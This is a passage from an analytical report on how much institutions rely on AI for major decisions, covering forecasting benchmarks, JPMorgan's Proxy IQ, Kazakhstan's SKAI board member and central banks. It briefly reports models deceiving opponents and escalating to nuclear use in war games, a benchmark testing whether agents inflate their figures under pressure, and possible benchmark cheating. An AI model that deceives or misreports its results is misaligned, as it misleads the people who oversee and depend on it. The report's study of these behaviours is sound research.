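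The evidence for the three parts is very uneven. METR's trend and the AGI surveys give evidence about capability, and surveys of AI use give evidence about adoption. Hardly anyone has measured decisiveness, so the choice between 0.5 and 0.2 is mostly guesswork. An institution could replace the guess with data by recording what its AI system proposed, what its staff thought beforehand and what the committee chose.

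The formula also leaves out institutions that rely on AI before it is good enough, as hospitals did with the sepsis tool. The sceptic gives an 80% chance that AI won't be capable by the deadline. If there were a 10% chance that the bank would adopt it anyway, and a 20% chance that it would then be decisive, this route would add 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.016. That is more than the 0.012 from the route in which AI is capable, so the sceptic could reasonably think that if AI does settle the bank's decisions, it will probably do so before it is good enough.

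## How well AI systems judge uncertain, high-stakes questions

METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete, mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer, but major decisions seldom have answers that can be checked. They require at least three abilities: predicting what each option would lead to, weighing the good results against the bad, and following a course of action for months as conditions change. A system that predicts very well could still run a ministry badly. The evidence is best on prediction, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

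### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for that question is (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better. For a forecaster who says 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 without knowing anything.

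Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Good calibration isn't enough for a good score, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones scores better.

### AI against the best human forecasters

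The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates some questions from data series, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty, because forecasters who took part at different times answered different questions.

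In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5 from early 2025, a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores are equivalent to being off by about 32 and 28 percentage points, respectively, on every question. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

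AI systems may already forecast as well as superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was the leading AI system. On market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events, it became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

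Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses the reasoning and produces the final probability. The result therefore applies to a purpose-built system, and a minister who types a question into a chatbot may not be using one.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated how often chance would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the one observed if both sides were equally accurate. This was 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14–16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower figures don't prove that the superforecasters were better, but a modest, real lead could easily produce them.

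The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figures on 1 December:

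| Season | Average score of the top bots against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros gave an 80% probability to an event that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it about 79.8%. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance.

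Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of the ten best bots almost matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. So a government that averaged the answers of whichever AI systems it had available might do much worse than the headline result suggests.

### The dispute over whether AI has caught up

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, started the argument in July with his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He judged that the best bots and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. If forced to guess, he would have put bots very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead elsewhere. His evidence included the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, where a bot from the company Preseen had finished third in the spring.

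In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued that nobody had run a proper contest between superforecasters and AI systems. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, and none of their questions overlapped with those that newer AI systems answered. Hatch proposed a match with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and said no leading AI company had accepted. Good Judgment would lose business if customers decided that AI was just as good, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness, saying its statistical comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

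The Metaculus results address part of Hatch's objection, because bots and Pros faced the same questions in the same season. Hatch points out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams after a long selection process. Superforecasters could still be better than both, though it would be surprising if bots that had matched ten professionals were far behind another elite group.

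On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. In August 2026, Dominus compared their scores in *The Copier Line* with what they would have got by repeating that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the site, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

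A system can therefore rank near the top on these questions by mostly trusting the market, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal judgment, especially on policy questions that have no market. This criticism doesn't apply to the questions that the institute generates from data, on which AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he called them close. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the question, but others can assess his reasoning. He used to think forecasting depended on a feel for how things usually go, which AI lacks. He now thinks people often rely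 on that feel because they don't have time for a full analysis, whereas AI can do a week's research in half an hour.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. That fits the evidence if "ordinary" means questions that resolve within months and have clear criteria. AI systems have a poorer record of forecasting progress in AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one.

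It is also unclear whether AI will keep improving once it matches the Pros. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that people are already near that limit. A tie with the Pros is consistent with their prediction. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, considers the prediction a good test and expects a decisive answer by about 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could still make expert forecasts much cheaper and faster, but institutions would have less reason to prefer its judgment to their best people's.

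### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

People who consult an accurate AI system may still make inaccurate forecasts. *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), described an experiment with nearly 300 executives and managers. They saw a chart of the chip-maker Nvidia's recent share prices, and each privately forecast the price a month later, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the share with one another.

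*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), from Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, reproduces the summary of an article on executives' forecasts. The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. The summary suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people feel sure of themselves, while colleagues supplied some useful scepticism.

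The finding about accuracy is weaker than the sample size suggests. Every participant forecast the same Nvidia share price, so one month's trading decided which group did better. If the price had risen sharply, the optimists would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it didn't depend on the price, and a confident executive is less likely to seek another opinion.

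The experiment is also weak evidence of how well AI itself forecasts share prices. The article appeared in July 2025, so the participants used a version of ChatGPT that is now at least 17 months old. According to Alexander, by July 2026 Preseen's bot had beaten every human entrant in a Metaculus finance tournament. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a 2026 forecasting system, many shares and a third group that got no advice. A result as bad as the original would suggest a problem with how people use AI advice, which better forecasts might not solve.

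### From a forecast to a policy

A government that knows what will probably happen still has to decide what to do about it. "Will inflation be above 3% next December?" is an ordinary forecasting question. A committee setting interest rates needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we raise the rate today, will inflation be above 3% next December?"

Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November article. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

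A correct answer to a conditional question, such as how high inflation will be if interest rates rise, can still mislead. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation to rise, so rate increases may coincide with high inflation even if each increase lowers it. A committee setting rates wants to know what its own choice would cause, with everything before that choice held fixed.

One approach is to ask for a separate forecast under each combination of other conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for AI. Alexander says at least one company already does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. They can't do this with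 a real economy, so good results in the game would be encouraging but indirect evidence.

Suppose an AI system could forecast the effects of a rate rise perfectly. It might find that the rise would cut the chance of high inflation from 40% to 25%, but increase the chance of a recession from 15% to 25%. (These numbers are invented.) If a recession is *w* times as bad as high inflation, the rise is worthwhile when:

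- 0.15 > 0.10 × *w*, that is, when *w* is less than 1.5

Two central bankers can accept the same forecast and still have good reason to vote differently on an interest rate rise. For example, one who thinks a recession and high inflation are equally bad should vote for the rise, while one who thinks a recession is twice as bad should vote against it. ForecastBench scores can't be used to decide which of them is right, because they disagree about how much unemployment is acceptable to keep prices stable.

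Better forecasts still help, since they narrow the disagreement to values, but only if people use them. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods by the think tank fp21, notes research showing that policymakers often ignore predictions. De Neufville suggests this is partly because decision-makers can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would change it.

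AI may be more useful here because it is cheap enough to ask about many alternatives. Astral Codex Ten reports that a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. These similar estimates could all be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040. But an official could ask such a system about a hundred variations of a policy for less than one human panel would cost.

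### Weighing values in a simulated nuclear crisis

It is hard to test how well AI weighs values because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Simulated crises at least show what models choose when their goals conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study published in February 2026, language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have all since been succeeded by stronger models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

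On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from total surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action to represent an accident, and told only that model that it was accidental.

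No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Payne found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. An official who had tested it only in open-ended games would have had no warning of this. For a government, such instability may matter more than a model's average aggression, because a real crisis will differ from the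 test scenarios.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like these offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and requires it to compare escalation with restraint. The model then works through specific scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use tends to occur when a side is about to lose a regional war, and it usually stays limited. The most common results are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

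Parts of Payne's design support the objection. The models may have escalated more because every game ended with a winner and accidents could only make matters worse. All the players were models, so the games can't show whether human leaders would have been more restrained. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario, though those models are now very old.

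Keay's simulations have a similar weakness. A model may produce limited nuclear wars because it has just read about them. Keay says human exercises support his finding about when nuclear weapons first appear, but two nuclear-armed powers have never fought a nuclear war, so neither set of results can be checked against a real one. The contrast still suggests that instructions and background material can strongly affect what a model recommends.

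The two studies show that skilled reasoning doesn't ensure restraint. Payne's models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed, and used that skill to deceive them. But neither study establishes which values the models hold, since playing a ruthless leader in a game isn't the same as advising a real one. The studies also can't show that AI weighs values worse than people do.

### Running a business for months

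Besides making a good initial choice, an AI system that ran a programme on its own would have to notice when its plan was failing, remember why it had chosen that plan, and change it. Researchers test these abilities with simulated businesses because they can use the bank balance as a score.

*YC-Bench* (April 2026) describes the main difficulty as staying coherent over hundreds or thousands of steps. An agent has to keep to its goal, retain important facts and avoid repetitive or made-up behaviour. In this test, the agent runs a start-up for a simulated year but can see only the last 20 turns of its history. It therefore has to keep notes, for example on which clients cheated it, to avoid repeating expensive mistakes.

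The clearest comparison with people is *MerchantBench* (July 2026), which put eight language models in charge of an online shop for 365 simulated days, using 98,843 real product records. Across 48 runs, the models performed substantially worse than the human baseline. If the runs were spread evenly across the models and the two agent frameworks they used, each combination had only three attempts. That is too few to rank the models with confidence, but a large gap across all of them is harder to attribute to chance.

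The gap may already be smaller, since AI improves quickly and these models date from July or earlier. Still, forecasting results from the same month showed that AI could match leading forecasters on separate questions, even though it fell well behind people at a job that required many connected decisions.

Test designers also have to balance realism against repeatability. *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) explains that in an earlier series, Vending-Bench, language models played the suppliers, which allowed real negotiation but meant that the same agent could meet a generous supplier in one run and a difficult one in the next. Tests with fixed rules are easier to repeat but have often left negotiation out. *E-Commerce Bench* tries to combine negotiation with repeatability by using scripted rules for both the negotiations and the economy. The newest test, *AutoVend* (October 2026), examines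 how an agent's performance changes over time and as its vending business grows, since an agent that can manage one site may not be able to manage many.

A good balance also doesn't show that the agent earned it honestly. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, June 2026), six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Eight models take turns running one roaster, while the same background model runs the other five firms. The study also tests whether agents inflate their figures under pressure to meet targets, since such pressure is a common cause of accounting fraud among human managers. A public agency would have the same worry about an AI system that both ran a programme and reported on its progress.

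Most public programmes would be harder to run than these shops. A shop's agent has one goal, profit, and can learn from each day's sales, whereas a pension reform has several conflicting goals and may take decades to show results. Humans' lead over AI on *MerchantBench* is therefore a reason to expect AI to take longer to reach levels 4 and 5, where it acts without waiting for approval. That lead matters much less for a system that only forecasts or recommends, because people still carry out the policy and can change course when it fails.

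## Companies and investors

Private companies can hand a decision to a machine more easily than a ministry or a central bank can. Few laws require a person to make their decisions, and many companies can measure the results in money. They also have rivals, so if competition pushes institutions to defer to AI, the signs should appear in business first. So far, machines make many small, fast business decisions alone, while people still formally make the large ones, with growing help from AI.

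### What adoption figures measure

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Surveys of workers give higher numbers. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% use it daily.

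These figures can all be right, because the Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people. A town might have nine shops that employ five people each and one factory that employs 155. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the town's businesses have adopted it, but 77.5% of its workers have an employer that uses it. Most American businesses are small, so a count of businesses mainly describes small ones. Gallup's 53% also includes people who used a chatbot only a few times in the year, some of whom may not have told their employer.

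Fewer companies see an effect on their profits than the wide use of AI might suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share has stopped rising. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has little reason to understate the effect. An employee who saves an hour on a report adds nothing to profit unless the company finds a good use for the hour. But the share would also stay flat if the companies that already gained from AI doubled their gains, because it only measures how many companies report an effect.

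None of these surveys asked what the AI decided. A survey of executives is slightly more relevant, since executives make most of a company's major decisions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. About 70% of the firms used AI, far above the Census Bureau's figure, but the survey covered other countries and drew its sample differently. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it.

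These executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, so it probably didn't determine most of their decisions. It could still have influenced their largest ones, because asking a chatbot whether to buy a competitor takes only a few minutes. In the experiment with Nvidia's share price, a short session with ChatGPT made executives more confident. The working paper dates from February 2026, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

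### JPMorgan's voting system

Shareholder votes show more clearly how an AI system fits into a decision. Shareholders in a public company vote on directors, executive pay and sometimes mergers. Fund managers vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest, a practice called proxy voting. A large manager votes at thousands of company meetings, many in the same few months, so managers often buy research and recommendations from proxy advisers. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis hold about 90% of this market, according to *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (Adams, Landau and colleagues, 2026).

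In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and turned to Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, gives recommendations to portfolio managers and helps manage the votes. According to a company memo described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, it covers every aspect of the US voting process.

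JPMorgan's employees still make the voting decisions. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), which took their current form in April, set out the process:

1. For some types of proposal, a fixed rule determines the vote. A committee of senior staff approves the rules every year, and employees can override a rule if they record their reasons.
2. Other proposals, such as executive pay, mergers and contested board elections, need a separate judgment. An employee called the proxy administrator decides whether to follow the firm's past practice or pass the question to portfolio managers.
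3. If the question goes to portfolio managers, they receive research and choose how to vote.
4. The administrator can take their choice to the committee, for example if JPMorgan owns a large stake or the managers disagree.

Neither AI nor Proxy IQ appears in this account of the process. But the guidelines allow staff to use only in-house research when they decide votes at US companies, and Proxy IQ is presumably a main source of that research. When a portfolio manager weighs Proxy IQ's recommendation against other research, the AI works at level 2. It may reach level 3 on routine proposals if the administrator sees one recommendation and simply confirms it.

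Staff have time to do more than that, but not much more. The stewardship team, which specialises in voting and talking to companies, had 31 members at the end of 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). If the team spent one hour on each of 3,000 US meetings and split the work evenly, each member would need about 97 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The team also covers other countries, but more than 1,000 investment professionals share the work of dealing with companies. An hour is enough to notice an odd recommendation, but probably not to redo the analysis behind it.

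The guidelines require a record whenever staff override a fixed rule. A similar record of how often staff depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations would be the best evidence of its influence.

Under the April guidelines, outside voting services still process JPMorgan's voting instructions. They can also decide how to vote in some cases, such as when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest or holds a company's shares only in certain index funds. They therefore have more formal authority over some of JPMorgan's votes than Proxy IQ has over any of them. Early reports exaggerated JPMorgan's break with outside firms. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan was "cutting all ties" with proxy advisers.

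### Why JPMorgan switched

JPMorgan may have adopted AI partly because it gave better or cheaper advice than people did, as the fast view would suggest, but the company also had a political reason. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, had criticised the proxy advisers for years. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that accused them of promoting political agendas. Adams and colleagues also describe a federal antitrust investigation into ISS and Glass Lewis, and legal action by several states.

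An institution may therefore move to AI because its human advisers have become a liability, even if the AI is no better. Here, AI replaced outside advisers, and JPMorgan's own staff lost no authority. They may have gained some real authority, because they now control the system that produces the advice. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that JPMorgan, after attacking the old gatekeepers of shareholder voting, may be becoming one itself.

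The switch could also make investors' votes less alike. Many investors used to buy advice from the same two firms. If each large investor builds its own system, their mistakes may become less correlated, which is the opposite of the "monoculture of advice" that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno fear. This benefit would shrink if the systems were built on the same language model.

Companies have begun to adapt to automated readers. Ervine (2026) writes in *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, "Proxy IQ"* that companies now have more reason to "draft for the bots" when preparing shareholder documents. One piece of advice is to avoid overusing words such as "might" and "possible", because an AI model may take them as signs of weak performance to come. An AI system can thus change what a board tells its shareholders before the system recommends anything. If companies learn which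 phrases the system favours, its recommendations will also become less informative.

### The first voting season

The results of the 2026 proxy season, which ran from January to June, largely followed earlier patterns, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports that only 19 of 2,179 votes on executive pay failed in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies.

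That is weak evidence that Proxy IQ gave good advice. A program that always recommended voting for the executives' pay would have been on the winning side more than 99% of the time, and the winning side can be wrong. Close contests and mergers would be the useful test. In those votes, one large investor could affect the outcome, and a good decision may take years to recognise.

Analysts disagree about whether ISS lost influence. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It compared average support for proposals that ISS backed with average support for those it opposed, on the theory that the gap would shrink if ISS lost influence.

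| Type of vote | Gap in 2025 (percentage points) | Gap in 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 26 | 28 |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | 18 | 24 |
| Shareholder proposals on governance | 35 | 23 |
| Uncontested elections of directors | 13.3 | 12.6 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore judge that proxy advisers remained influential but their recommendations became "less determinative" because investors relied more on their own analysis.

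Both could be right, because the gap reflects more than ISS's influence. ISS opposed 8.3% of pay plans, down from 9.2% the year before. If it dropped its objections to borderline plans, the plans it still opposed would have been worse on average, and investors might have rejected them without any advice. Similarly, the gap on governance proposals narrowed because ISS backed many more of them, including some that most investors disliked.

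The gap is also too crude to detect one investor's change of method. Suppose JPMorgan owned 2% of every company and had always followed ISS. If it then ignored ISS completely, the gap would shrink by about two percentage points, which is no larger than the ordinary changes in the table. Comparing JPMorgan's votes on similar proposals in 2025 and 2026 would be more informative, but the effect of the AI would still be hard to separate from that of the seven specialists who joined the stewardship team in 2025.

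### Whether other investors followed

Wells Fargo's investment and wealth management arm followed later in January with its own voting system. Carter and colleagues describe it as AI-enabled, but Banking Dive describes a platform from the technology company Broadridge that supports administration and vote processing, which is different from recommending how to vote. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the change excludes Wells Fargo's mutual funds, because another company manages them and votes their shares.

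The largest asset managers have mostly taken other approaches. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that these managers reorganised their voting teams, relied less on advisers' standard guidelines and gave more clients a choice over how to vote. BlackRock, for example, split its voting team in two. None of these steps requires AI to recommend a vote, though AI may well help with the research.

In December 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it easier for some managers to avoid deciding how to vote their clients' shares. Under its new guidance, firms that run index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain or hand the decision to someone else, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. The SEC also approves of passing votes through to the fund's investors, and of "mirror" voting, in which a fund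 votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

A fund manager who finds 3,000 meetings too many to study can vote at fewer of them, so the number of votes doesn't have to lead the manager to use AI. A benefits agency can't choose to handle fewer claims, so heavy volume may be a stronger reason to automate there.

### An AI member of a sovereign wealth fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appeared to go much further than JPMorgan when it gave an AI system a seat on its board. The fund controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, railway and energy companies. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion, as cited in Smolina (2026), *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. Many of the board's decisions are major because it approves the fund's budget, bond issues and purchases of stakes in companies.

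In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced the AI system SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said people and technology were starting to make decisions together.

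SKAI's recorded contribution to its first meeting was a report that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and would go well over the annual plan. This is level 1 work, which an employee with a spreadsheet could have done. The official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), repeats that SKAI has voting rights but describes no vote.

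The same account lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which would mean there were fewer contracts than suppliers. This may be a typing error by the press office rather than a mistake by SKAI, but an attentive director would have asked about it.

The attendance table in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 annual report, shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election on 26 September. The board decides by simple majority. The report lists the main subjects the board considered, but not how SKAI or the human directors voted, so it doesn't establish whether SKAI has cast a vote.

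The board met 21 times in 2025, five times in person and 16 times by absentee vote. At least two of SKAI's seven meetings must therefore have been absentee meetings, and the attendance figures show that SKAI missed only one of the seven. So it took part in at least one absentee meeting. Either SKAI submitted a vote, or the fund counted something less, such as an analysis, as taking part.

Other documents are inconsistent about SKAI's status. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) lists the board's size as "eight people", which matches the fund's own lists only if SKAI is counted. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* also counts SKAI among eight members, but not among the four independent directors, although the fund had announced it as independent. A footnote there describes SKAI as the first AI system in Central Asia to be part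 of a board and says its data stay on the fund's premises, but does not mention a vote. An appendix to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes SKAI as a "new tool" for better governance.

Even a real vote would give SKAI limited power. If all seven human directors vote, SKAI can change the result only when they split four to three, by voting with the minority to produce a tie. SKAI would share decision authority but would not operate at level 4 or 5, because its choices could not take effect without human votes.

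SKAI's analysis could matter more than its vote. If SKAI prepared the recommendation on each of the 79 issues the board considered in a year, and directors usually accepted its recommendations, SKAI would be working at level 3 whether or not it voted. The annual report confirms that the board used AI to help prepare recommendations, but does not show how often directors followed them.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The board supervises the fund's managers, but SKAI comes from the fund itself, and its information about the fund comes from documents the fund supplies. A human director can also call a former employee or visit a building site. The government, as the sole shareholder, chooses the board, and the prime minister chairs it. Smolina adds that the government helps set the investment priorities of the companies the fund owns, so some major decisions may be largely settled before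 any director, human or digital, considers them.

SKAI has been less prominent in 2026. The board reviewed the fund's results for January to July, but the government's report of the meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2026), did not mention SKAI. On 11 November, investigators detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December, Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and ordered proposals for reform within a month.

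The government had promised that SKAI would make the fund more transparent and reduce the influence of "human factors". Although SKAI had a seat on the board, the public saw no evidence that it had caught a problem. The detention doesn't prove that SKAI failed, since Zhakupov has only been accused and nobody has shown that the alleged offence left traces in the documents SKAI could read.

### Trading, lending and small choices that add up

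Machines have had much more authority over small financial choices, and for much longer. An automated trading program buys and sells within limits that people set in advance, without anyone approving each order. This is level 5, and it became common long before language models. Trading has all four features that might lead an institution to hand over decisions early: extreme time pressure, a huge number of choices, results that are easy to measure, and few legal barriers. Shareholder voting also involves many choices and tight deadlines, but its results are hard to measure, and people still cast the votes.

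Choosing investments to hold for years is closer to a major decision, but it is harder to show that AI does it well. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the bank's AI agents beat the past results of a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds in every test, but that its researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. A model tested on past markets may have learned from its training data which investments did well. A real test has to use future prices, which takes years for long-term investments.

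Small automatic choices can also combine into a large event that nobody chose. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to share prices. A person had set it to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other automated traders quickly passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster.

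Loan decisions add up in the same way, but more slowly. Lenders can let software approve or refuse loans alone (level 5) or let staff stop a decision before it takes effect (level 4). If a lender receives a million applications for $10,000 loans and raises its required credit score so that it approves 55% instead of 60%, it makes 50,000 fewer loans and lends $500 million less. Changing the required score is a major decision, like choosing the criteria for benefit claims.

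If the software, rather than a manager, sets the required score to keep losses below a target, the software has made the $500 million decision, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make. The effect is larger if many lenders buy the same score, because an applicant refused by one is likely to be refused by the others.

Proxy IQ could produce a similar effect even though people cast the votes. If it rated one kind of pay plan slightly too harshly, each recommendation might look reasonable to the manager who read it, but across 3,000 companies the recommendations would amount to a policy on executive pay that nobody at JPMorgan had adopted. Managers who checked one company at a time would probably miss the bias, so someone would have to compare the recommendations across companies.

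## Central banks

Nearly all the uses of AI that central banks have publicly described come before the rate-setting committee votes, when staff collect data, forecast inflation and prepare the committee's papers.

### From data to vote

Most rate decisions go through the six stages below, though the details differ between central banks. Many of the examples come from *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, the overview of a March 2026 bulletin from the Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central bank statisticians. The error-checking example comes from *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) submitted to the G20 group of large economies.

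| Stage | What happens | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff collect and check figures on prices, wages and lending | Denmark's central bank tracks demand for skills in job advertisements; the European Central Bank (ECB) looks for errors in money-market data |
| Forecast | Staff estimate where inflation and output are heading | The Philippine central bank found that indicators built from news reports can improve inflation forecasts |
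| Risk assessment | Staff estimate how far inflation could stray from the forecast | The ECB uses a machine-learning model of inflation risk |
| Staff briefing | Economists present forecasts and scenarios to the committee | The Bank of Italy tested AI summaries of its *Economic Bulletin* |
| Committee vote | Members discuss the options and vote | Researchers simulate committees, but the real votes remain with people |
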